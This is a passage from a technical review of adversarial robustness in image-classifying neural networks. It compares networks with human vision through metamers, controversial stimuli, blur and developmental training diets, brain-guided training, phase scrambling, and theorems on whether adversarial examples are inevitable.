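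Participants sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers made from the early stages of standard networks closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. For metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise, people's accuracy was near chance. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on stylised pictures, which means that a preference for texture over shape does not explain why people failed to recognise the late-stage metamers.

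Adversarial training made the metamers of all five vision networks tested considerably easier for people to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs, even with only 16 categories to choose from, which makes lucky guesses fairly common.

Part of the improvement might come from robust networks' preference for lower frequencies, since metamers from standard networks look noisy. To test this, Feather and colleagues made metamers from a standard AlexNet while penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The smoother metamers were easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained network, so smoothness can account for only part of the benefit.

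A network's robustness score is evidently a poor guide to how human-like it is. Across 26 standard and robust networks, robustness correlated with how well people recognised the metamers (0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks as a group differed from the rest. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample of this size can't rule out a modest relationship.

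Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which tended to fail on the same ones as people did. This suggests that many of the mismatches come from quirks of individual networks rather than a general difference between artificial and human vision. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise, so adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks.

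### Predictions about the brain

Networks can also serve as models of the brain. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. For each network, they fitted a formula to predict activity in brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Standard and robust networks made similarly accurate predictions for new photographs.

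An attacker could drastically change the standard networks' predictions using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 5, which a pilot test suggested people could not detect. For example, a perturbed image of a face could produce a predicted response far outside the normal range. The robust networks' predictions were much more stable.

Perturbations computed for one standard network usually had little effect on another's predictions, while those computed for robust networks transferred better. Larger perturbations from robust networks also changed the pictures in ways people could interpret. Raising the face area's predicted response made pictures more face-like, and raising the place area's predicted response turned people into parts of the background.

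McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed pictures, so these results are only predictions about the brain. Perturbations from robust networks also had to be larger to produce the same predicted change. Their size could help them transfer, although random noise of equal size did not work as well. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) provides more direct evidence from other primates. It describes using subtle changes to natural images to push activity in high-level visual areas towards patterns chosen in advance.

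### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

These experiments show that robust networks share more with people than standard networks do, but they don't show whether robust networks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. Controversial stimuli are a stricter test of this. Researchers optimise these pictures to make two networks give different answers, so at least one network must disagree with any given person.

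Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had earlier used this method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When a standard network disagreed with a robust one, people usually agreed with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in the picture, so it was hard to say which network was right.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided most of this problem by searching among pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates fairly realistic images from lists of numbers. They used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. For a picture x and two target categories A and B, they minimised

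−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities given by two of the classifiers. The value is near zero only when one classifier is confident that the picture shows, say, a lion, and the other is confident that it shows a race car. The search tried many variations of BigGAN's input, kept moving towards the best ones, and did not need the classifiers' gradients.

Six pairs of classifiers and eight categories produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two target labels with no time limit and rating their confidence. Each picture received ten judgments.

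| Comparison | Match with people's choices | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Four robust networks, on pictures made to target them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% (majority of other people) |
| The same, when participants were certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% (majority of other people) |
| Seventeen further robust networks, all pictures | 67.3% on average | 81.3% (one person compared with another) |

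The four networks' scores had to average 50 percent, because on every picture one targeted network matches the participant's choice and the other does not. The individual scores could still have differed widely. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the networks, that network scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent. With real participants, all four scored near 50 percent, so none stood out as especially human-like, even on pictures that all ten viewers classified the same way.

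These scores also don't measure how often robust networks disagree with people in general, because the researchers searched for disagreements. Two networks that matched people on nearly all pictures could still score 50 percent each if the search found their rare mistakes.

Networks that the search did not target give a fairer comparison. Each of the four networks matched people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on pictures designed to make two of the others disagree. The 17 further networks, which were not used to make the pictures, ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 percent. All were above chance, but they agreed with a typical person much less often than another person did. They also agreed with one another only 67.2 percent of the time, so the robust networks did not share an alternative to human judgment.

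Even this comparison favours people somewhat. The pictures were designed to be difficult for robust networks, and nobody can yet search in the same way for pictures on which two particular human visual systems disagree. Such a search might reveal quirks in human vision too. Reznik and colleagues also didn't test standard networks, so we can't tell from their experiment how much adversarial training had already helped.

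### How both sets of findings can be true

Adversarial training constrains a network only close to its training pictures. A straight line from a photograph of a lion to one of a race car typically has an L2 length of about 130. Training with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 covers at most about 6 units at each end, leaving more than 90 percent of the line unconstrained. The network's design, its other training and chance determine where the boundary between the two categories falls.

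BigGAN's pictures did not have to stay close to any photograph. Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's answers stable only for images close to those it was trained on, so Reznik and colleagues don't regard their result as a failure of the method. People aren't limited in this way, and most agreed about these unusual pictures. Late-stage metamers can also be far from any photograph, which may be why people still have trouble recognising them even when the network has had adversarial training.

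This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations had a norm of 30, ten times the budget used to train the network, and still changed what people saw. Some of what a network learns from adversarial training evidently carries over to larger changes. But their experiment tested whether strengthening the network's evidence for "frog" also gives people more reason to say "frog". A network and a person can more easily share this kind of evidence than a boundary between categories. Both may treat a wide mouth and bulging eyes as evidence for "frog", yet classify an animal differently if it has those features and a beak. Controversial stimuli are designed to contain such conflicting evidence.

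The type of adversarial training may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained with L2 budgets, and found that networks trained with L-infinity budgets were significantly worse at shifting people's judgements towards a chosen category. Reznik and colleagues generated their pictures using only networks trained with L-infinity budgets. Networks trained with L2 budgets might agree with people more often on controversial pictures, but the experiment did not compare the two.

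Stronger adversarial training of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap. Among the 17 further networks, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with accuracy under attack, accuracy on ordinary pictures, or size. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what pictures in each category look like as well as how to tell the categories apart. This gives them some basis for classifying pictures far from the training photographs. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones did, but it is not yet known whether their boundaries between ImageNet categories would also be more human-like.

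## Does giving a network human-like frequency use make it robust?

Adversarial training changes a network's robustness and its frequency use at the same time, so it can't show whether one causes the other. Comparing existing networks can't show it either, because they usually differ in other ways too.

A causal test changes only how a network uses spatial frequencies and then attacks the network. If human-like frequency use protects a network, making its frequency use more human-like should make it harder to fool. Subramanian and colleagues called for such experiments after their masking study. They suggested that narrowing a network's channel to match the human one might make it more robust, although the more robust of their adversarially trained networks had wider channels.

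### Blur training and visual-cortex front ends

People often see blurred images, because vision is coarse away from the centre of gaze and the eye can't focus on everything at once, but training photographs are mostly sharp. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) proposed that training on sharp photographs makes convolutional networks rely too much on high spatial frequencies, and they trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), training with strong blur made networks' responses more similar to those in macaque visual cortex, made the networks more robust to image perturbations and increased their shape bias.

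Other blur experiments had weaker effects. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures made networks almost as tolerant of blur as people, but improved their recognition of global shapes only slightly, if at all. Moving from blurred to sharp pictures during training, much as an infant's vision sharpens, brought little benefit. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes an earlier experiment in which starting with blur helped only while blurred pictures stayed in the training set, and contrasts this with its own results.

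Some researchers built the frequency filters into the network. In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues observed in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* that convolutional networks were harder to attack if one of their layers closely matched V1, the primary visual cortex of primates. They then designed VOneNets, which put a fixed model of V1 in front of an ordinary network. The model has filters for different frequencies and orientations, and its responses vary randomly, as those of real cells do.

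The DiCarlo Lab, which released the networks, reports that they outperformed their base networks by 18 percent and the leading methods of the time by 3 percent on a benchmark that combines white-box attacks with everyday image damage. All parts of the V1 model contributed, so frequency tuning doesn't account for the whole gain. The model's random responses, for example, make it harder for an attacker to compute a useful gradient.

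### A developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures degraded to imitate how human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision mature. They fitted smooth curves to measurements of all three from birth to 25 years and used the curves to set how much to degrade the pictures at each simulated age. All tests used ordinary clear pictures, so the trained networks had no input filter that could confuse an attacker.

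Acuity sets the amount of blur. For a picture w pixels wide and an acuity x, the standard deviation of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x).

An acuity of 20/600 means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal vision can see at 600 feet. In a 224-pixel picture, this acuity corresponds to a blur of about 9 pixels, which halves the amplitude of detail at about 5 cycles per image, far below the human channel. At 20/20, the blur is 0.3 pixels and has almost no effect. Each picture is also a blend of its grey and full-colour versions, and the share of colour grows with age.

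For contrast sensitivity, the program computes the Fourier transform and deletes every component whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the picture's strongest component, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets the threshold at birth, and λ affects how quickly it falls. One version of the diet used a β of 0.0001 and a λ of 150. If C is 0 at birth, the program deletes components with less than 1/10,000 of the strongest one's power, which is 1/100 of its amplitude. If C is 0.9 at 225 months, the threshold falls to about 1/150,000 of the strongest one's power.

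This step changes the frequency content as well as the contrast. Fine gratings are usually the weakest in a natural image, so the threshold mostly removes fine detail, much as blur does. Unlike blur, it keeps strong fine gratings and removes faint coarse ones.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With standard training, it had a shape bias of 0.34 on the cue-conflict test and labelled 63 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. They tried three versions of the diet:

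- The version that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65 percent.
- A balanced version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy to about 59 percent.
- The version that favoured shape reached 0.90, close to the human score of about 0.96. It spent four times as many passes through the training pictures on each simulated year as the first version did.

To separate the three aspects of vision, the researchers trained networks on every combination of them, a method they call controlled rearing. Contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, acuity alone 0.41, and acuity with colour 0.44, compared with 0.85 for all three. They conclude that contrast matters much more than blur, which most earlier studies had emphasised. Each combination was trained only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.41. However, the contrast threshold also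 removes fine detail, so the experiment doesn't fully separate contrast from spatial frequency. The result may partly show that selective removal works better than uniform blur.

The order of the pictures had some effect too. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same kinds of degradation in random order, its shape bias was lower from about 20 simulated months onwards. This result differs from the blur study in which order hardly mattered, perhaps because that study varied only blur.

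A network's shape bias can rise merely because it gets worse at recognising textures, so a second test is useful. Lu and colleagues used scenes whose layout forms a hidden shape, such as a city arranged to look like a cat. The network trained to favour shape named the hidden shape in 36 percent of these pictures, compared with 9 percent for a standard ResNet-50 and 14 percent for one trained on stylised pictures. The diet therefore seems to teach networks more about overall shape, although they still miss most hidden shapes.

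### How strong were the attacks?

The network trained on the balanced diet was more accurate than the standard network under three attacks: 39 percent versus 11 percent under projected gradient descent, 40 versus 17 under the fast gradient sign method, and 32 versus 13 under the fast gradient method, a related one-step attack.

These seemingly large gains were measured against extremely small perturbations. For projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, the largest budget was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about one sixteenth of the common budget of 4/255. It is also about a quarter of one brightness step in a standard 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image in that format would round the perturbation away. The fast gradient method had a budget of up to 0.3. If this refers to the L2 norm, as it usually does for that attack, a typical pixel value in a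 224-by-224-pixel image changes by only about 0.2/255.

Even these perturbations did considerable damage. The attacked network lost about a third of its correct answers, assuming it was the one that labelled about 59 percent of clear ecoset pictures correctly. Lu and colleagues did not report white-box attacks at the budgets most other researchers use, so the diet may give little protection against those.

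They also report better results against "black-box attacks", which were random noise rather than computed perturbations. The strongest Gaussian and uniform noise had an L2 norm of 100, or about 66/255 per pixel value in a 224-pixel image. At that strength, the network trained on the diet was about 50 percent more accurate than the standard one. With the strongest impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, it was about three times as accurate. Robustness to such visible damage is valuable, but it is different from resistance to adversarial perturbations.

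Lu and colleagues compared the diet-trained network with control networks that had adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The control networks did well against the white-box attacks but worse than the diet-trained network on random noise and most everyday image damage, though JPEG compression was an exception. Adversarial training also took 4.62 times as much computing time. The researchers call the diet a "competitive alternative", which is fair for image damage, but their results give no reason to prefer it for adversarial perturbations.

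The experiment is also an incomplete test of the frequency hypothesis. Lu and colleagues did not measure the networks' channels with masking noise or compute the spectra of the perturbations, so we don't know whether the diet made frequency use more human-like. When they trained networks on one aspect of vision at a time, contrast sensitivity protected them most against attacks, and training on all three aspects together protected them more.

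### Networks trained to match the brain

A more direct test began with networks that had become more robust for another reason. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match human brain responses, a method they call neural guidance. The ventral visual stream is the series of brain areas people use to recognise objects, running from V1 through V2 and V4 to areas that respond to whole objects and scenes.

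The brain data came from one person, who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs in a high-resolution scanner. This is too few pictures to train a classifier, so the researchers first trained a separate network for each of seven brain areas to predict the area's response to any picture. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs and match one area's predicted responses at the same time, by minimising

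classification loss + α · ‖n(x) − g(x)‖².

For a picture x, g(x) is the predicted brain response and n(x) is the classifier's estimate of it. The number α sets how much weight the match gets.

Networks guided by later visual areas were generally harder to fool. V1 and V2 gave some protection, V4 gave more, and TO, an area near the end of the series, gave the most. The pattern held for five kinds of attack, and brain data from three other people showed a similar pattern. Guidance by random signals, or by the brain's responses to the wrong pictures, did not help, so the benefit came from information about the pictures.

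TO's lead may partly reflect better data, since it also had the clearest brain signals. None of the 16 networks compared had undergone adversarial training, the main defence, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is relative to what that training achieves.

### The 0.98 correlation

In 2026, Shao and colleagues asked whether neural guidance works by changing frequency use. They measured what share of each perturbation's energy fell in each frequency band for the seven guided networks and four controls. They then compared the change in each share, relative to an unguided network, with the gain in robustness.

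| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Networks whose perturbations had more energy in the human channel were almost always more robust. The rank correlation across the ten networks was 0.98, so ranking them by energy and by robustness gives the same order except for about two swaps between neighbours. Different budgets and attacks gave similar spectra.

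The correlations are less independent than they appear in the table. The energy shares add up to 100 percent, so when a network's share in the finest band falls, its share in at least one other band must rise. The ten networks also came from a single method that changed many things at once.

Shao and colleagues cite the 2023 masking study by Subramanian and colleagues as linking robustness to a concentration on the human channel, but that study found the reverse among adversarially trained networks. The two findings can both hold, because perturbation spectra show each band relative to the others, while masking tests each band separately.

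### Steering networks by phase scrambling

Shao and colleagues next tried to produce the frequency preferences without any brain data. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on photographs in 50 categories and altered either 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures. In the altered pictures, one band kept its phases and the others had theirs scrambled. For a grating with phase φ, the new phase is

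φ′ = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)],

where φᵣ is a random phase and M depends on frequency. An M of 1 keeps the original phase, and an M of 0 replaces it. Every grating keeps its amplitude, so the scrambled bands are as strong as before but no longer help identify the object. A network that relies on them will make mistakes in training and should learn to rely on the intact band instead.

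Ordinary filtering does less to discourage the network from using unwanted frequencies. It removes them from some pictures but doesn't make them misleading, so the network can still use them wherever they remain. When the researchers tried filtering, it changed frequency use less precisely and did not improve robustness under any condition.

Scrambling also separates two possible sources of benefit that earlier blur experiments could not. In a 224-pixel image, a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, one of the settings Shao and colleagues took from earlier work, keeps half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and a quarter at the centre of the human channel. Any benefit from the blur could therefore have come from the low frequencies or from the part of the human channel that survived.

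| What kept its phases in the altered training pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The human channel | Lower, and lower still with more altered pictures |
| Frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a blur would pass, including part of the human channel | Similar or slightly higher |
| The human channel in some pictures, frequencies below 3.5 in others | Lower |
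| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 | Lower, by a larger amount |

The networks trained to rely on the human channel became easier to fool, the opposite of what one would expect from the 0.98 correlation. The training had worked as intended, since their adversarial perturbations gained energy in the target band. Each condition was repeated with five random starts and tested at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

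The last two rows test whether a network needs these bands. Scrambling the human channel did some harm, but scrambling the coarsest frequencies did more, so the human channel has no special role in keeping a network robust.

The low-frequency networks did become slightly more robust. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained another set of them with the same recipe as the brain-guided networks. These shifted towards low frequencies about two to four times as much as the guided networks did. Yet the network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image was no more robust than any of the guided ones. The one trained with a mixture of blur-shaped masks was only as robust as a network guided by a middle-ranking brain area, and that guided network had hardly shifted towards low frequencies. If low frequencies were the main source of protection, a much larger shift should have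 given more of it.

*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, a conference abstract by the same group (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim that none of the frequency biases improved robustness. The full paper is more precise and reports a modest low-frequency benefit.

The paper's formula centres the human-channel mask at log₂ f = 4.5, with f in cycles per image. Read literally, this is 22.6 cycles per image, which is below the human channel. Subramanian and colleagues counted their 4.5 octaves from 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles per image. The formula may just be loosely written, since the paper describes the channel as 28 to 56 cycles per image and reports that sensitivity rose in the intended range. But if the mask was centred at 22.6, it scrambled most of the phase information at the true centre of the channel, and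 the main result would need repeating.

### Why might a narrower focus do harm?

One possible reason is that a neuron using fewer frequencies has less evidence for an attacker to cancel. Suppose a neuron tells cats from dogs by adding up evidence from many gratings, weighting each in proportion to the strength of its evidence. The smallest perturbation that cancels the evidence has an L2 norm of √E, where E is the total energy of the evidence the neuron uses. If the energy is spread evenly over four octaves, a neuron that uses only one octave has a quarter of the E of a neuron that uses all four, so the attacker needs a perturbation only half as large.

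On this account, using a wide range of frequencies helps because an attacker must overcome more evidence. A shift towards low frequencies could still help a standard network if it had been giving too much weight to faint, fine gratings. The account fits the results of the phase-scrambling experiments and the wide channels of adversarially trained networks, but the studies did not test it, and deep networks may behave differently.

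Phase scrambling also did not give the networks a human channel as the masking experiments define it. It moved some of their sensitivity into the band people use, while at least half of the training pictures were left unaltered. Shao and colleagues did not measure how much noise the networks tolerated in other bands, so the robustness of a network that is human-like by the noise test used on people remains untested.

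They also raise the possibility that building frequency preferences into the network's structure would work better than changing the training pictures. Changing the pictures pushes the whole network in one direction, whereas individual brain cells have their own fixed preferences, which vary widely within a single area. Li and colleagues did improve robustness by putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a network, but such a layer also changes the gradients an attacker uses, which makes the source of the improvement hard to identify.

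### Why do the two studies differ?

Lu and colleagues present human-like visual training as a way to make networks robust, while Shao and colleagues conclude that frequency use explains little of their robustness. Much of the disagreement may come from attack size. Shao and colleagues' smallest perturbation budget, 1/255, is about four times Lu and colleagues' largest. A change to a network that slightly increases the perturbation needed to fool it can greatly improve accuracy at a very small budget and make almost no difference at a larger one.

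The studies also changed different things. The developmental diet mainly removed fine and faint detail early in training, so it most resembles the other study's low-frequency training, which also helped a little. No experiment here, including the diet, showed a benefit from concentrating on the human channel.

The diet included changes in contrast, which phase scrambling excludes by design because it preserves every amplitude. These changes were the most effective part of the diet. They may help by teaching a network to ignore weak signals at any frequency, which would be useful against perturbations made of many faint gratings. The studies also used different networks and training sets. One trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures, and the other trained ResNet-18 on 50 categories.

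Testing diet-trained networks at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and measuring their spatial-frequency channels with masking noise, would settle much of this question. Until then, the phase-scrambling study is the stronger evidence about frequency use, because it included a check that frequency use had changed and used more demanding attack budgets.

### Does robustness come from how categories are arranged?

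If frequency use doesn't explain the benefit of neural guidance, something else in the brain data must. Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequency-biased networks had become more brain-like. They measured how far apart 1,000 photographs were in each network's internal representation and compared those distances with the distances in the brain responses. Most of the frequency-biased networks resembled the brain no more than ordinary ones did. Favouring the same frequencies as the brain apparently didn't make them extract the same information from those frequencies.

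They propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges its representations of pictures. Near its output, ResNet-18 describes each picture with 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. The points for pictures of dogs form one cloud, called a category manifold, and the points for pictures of cats form another. If the clouds are compact and a flat boundary separates them easily, a small change to a picture is less likely to move its point across the boundary. Features that stay stable when an object moves or turns would help produce such clouds. Coarse shape is one such feature, so a preference for certain frequencies could be a by-product of this arrangement.

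Some experimental evidence supports this. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 revision of the neural guidance paper, reports that category manifolds become smaller and easier to separate along the human ventral stream. Guided networks acquired these properties, which predicted how much robustness the networks gained.

That is another correlation, but the researchers also tried an intervention called manifold guidance, which they explained in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session. It matches a network to the brain at the level of whole categories rather than individual pictures. This reproduced the general pattern, in which later brain areas gave more protection. The paper describes the match as qualitative, so category geometry may account for only part of the benefit.

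Separation alone can't be sufficient. Suppose a picture's point lies a distance d from the boundary, and the network turns a pixel change of size ε into a movement of at most Kε. The picture is safe if

Kε < d.

Multiplying all 512 numbers by two doubles the separation between categories, d, but it also doubles K, which measures how strongly the network amplifies small changes, so the network is no harder to fool. Ordinary training already separates the categories of clear photographs quite well, yet standard networks are still fragile. A useful arrangement has to make d large relative to K.

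In the 2024 experiments, guided networks responded more smoothly to small changes. To test whether smoothness alone explained their robustness, the researchers compared them with networks smoothed by weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. At similar smoothness, the guided networks were more resistant to perturbations computed for an ordinary network. They may have arranged categories better, or they may only have had different weaknesses from the ordinary network.

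It is also unclear which geometric properties matter most. Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner compared 21 geometric measures across more than 1,200 networks. A signal-to-noise measure best predicted how well a network matched human brain activity. It did better than manifold capacity, which measures how easily categories can be separated. They did not test robustness. To test the geometric account directly, researchers could give networks compact, well-separated categories without using brain data, hold their frequency use constant, and attack them with perturbations of ordinary size.

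## Is the mismatch fundamental?

Frequency use and shape bias each explain at most part of the mismatch, and Reznik and colleagues found that even robust networks draw category boundaries differently from people. One possible reason is that any classifier in a high-dimensional space must have adversarial examples, in which case people have them too. Another is that the way neural networks are built makes them fragile. A third is that their training data and objective reward them for using patterns that people ignore. Researchers can change how they build and train networks, but if high-dimensional geometry is the cause, there may be no solution.

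### Errors in noise and errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial images to a more ordinary weakness, which is that networks misclassify some pictures with random noise added. In a space with many dimensions, even a few such mistakes can mean that a misclassified picture lies very close to the original.

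The argument is exact for a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Noise pushes a picture in many directions at once, but only the push straight towards the boundary can change the answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel value, that push also has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are. So if the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original picture to the boundary is

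d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area under the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1 percent, it is −2.33.

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is 0.233 away. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a typical noise pattern has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In a 224-pixel colour picture, the noise has a norm of about 39 but the nearest error is still 0.233 away, which is 167 times closer. A perturbation with a norm of 0.233, spread evenly over that picture, changes each value by only 0.15/255.

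Making fewer errors helps little. Even if the classifier got only one noisy copy in a million wrong, the boundary would be 0.475 away, only about twice as far.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the linear formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise strength at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of noisy copies of the panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The adversarially trained network fit the formula worst, and its errors were further away than predicted.

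### Are people in the same position?

Nobody can map the boundaries between a person's categories, so the linear formula may not apply to people. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. It implies that if a classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are typically farthest away when the boundary is flat. Since people also make mistakes, Veerabadran and colleagues interpret this to mean that people may inevitably have adversarial examples, though not necessarily the same ones as networks.

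The theorem constrains human vision less than it appears to, because it describes images that already have noise added. A clear photograph may be far from any error even if its noisy copies are close to one.

The theorem also assumes that the same picture always gets the same answer, but people's answers vary, and some of their errors are lapses of attention. If a person has the same 1 percent chance of misnaming every noisy picture, there is no picture they usually get wrong, and the theorem sets no limit on their robustness. The limit depends only on consistent mistakes, and an overall error rate doesn't measure how many of those there are.

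A direct test would be a white-box attack on a person, which nobody can compute. People may therefore seem robust partly because the attacks on them are weak. The closest experiment, reported in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), used a monkey. The researchers recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They fitted a robust network to the responses and used it to compute perturbations for each site. They then showed the monkey each perturbed picture for 100 milliseconds, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the process over six days.

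To compare the sites with artificial neurons, the researchers divided the change in response by the response's usual variation across clean pictures. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks trained with an L2 budget of 3. The sites' sensitivity could be higher than measured, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, perturbations with a norm of 1 became 2.7 times as effective. For scale, turning one pixel from black to white is a change with a norm of 1.73. Perturbations with a norm of about 4 were enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as to those from its favourite.

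In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) objected that a visual system can be robust even if its individual neurons are sensitive. If many cells together carry the information about an object's category, a perturbation computed for one of them may leave the rest almost unchanged. They assume that the pictures did not fool the monkey, but its recognition was not tested, since it only had to keep its gaze steady. Their objection is sound, but Guo et al.'s result still makes it harder to argue that brains are robust because each of their cells is robust.

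### Does geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

A stronger theorem, from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), does not depend on errors in noise. It treats each picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a category. A random picture from that category is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

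1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the category's pictures anywhere in the cube, and it is 1 if they fill the cube evenly. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99 percent. A distance of 1 is tiny for a 224-pixel colour picture, because the cube measures 388 from corner to corner.

But almost every point in the cube looks like random noise rather than a photograph. If a category's pictures fill a cube half as wide in every dimension, U is 2^150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 182. That is more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

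Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) made this exception precise in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category's pictures are concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible images, whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. Concentration alone does not guarantee one, because two categories could occupy the same small region. If the regions are also well separated, a robust classifier does exist, although the proof gives no general way to find it. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as an example of robust classification, but people have never been tested against the strongest attacks.

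Real pictures do seem to be concentrated. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the content. As resolution rose, each category occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space of possible images, contrary to what the inevitability theorems usually assume. Yet networks also became easier to fool. The researchers leave open how much of this comes from geometry and how much from the networks' architecture.

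Other researchers have estimated how robust a classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures could be. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that geometry was not the only cause of existing networks' vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates that, at a budget of 8/255, the best possible classifier would fail on only 6.3 percent of pictures, compared with 18.1 percent in earlier work. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network failed on 54 percent. Geometry therefore allows much more robust classifiers, at least for these small pictures, though it may be impossible to train a network that reaches the limit.

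### Features that predict the label but mean nothing to people

If robust classifiers can exist, training may steer networks away from them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that standard training does not discourage a network from using them.

They define a feature f as any calculation that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

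E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

E is the average over all pictures. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

For example, suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can lower that correlation by at most 0.1. The correlation under attack is still at least 0.7, so the feature is robust. If another feature has a correlation of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 1, its correlation under attack is −0.7. This second feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but the attacker can make it point to the wrong category.

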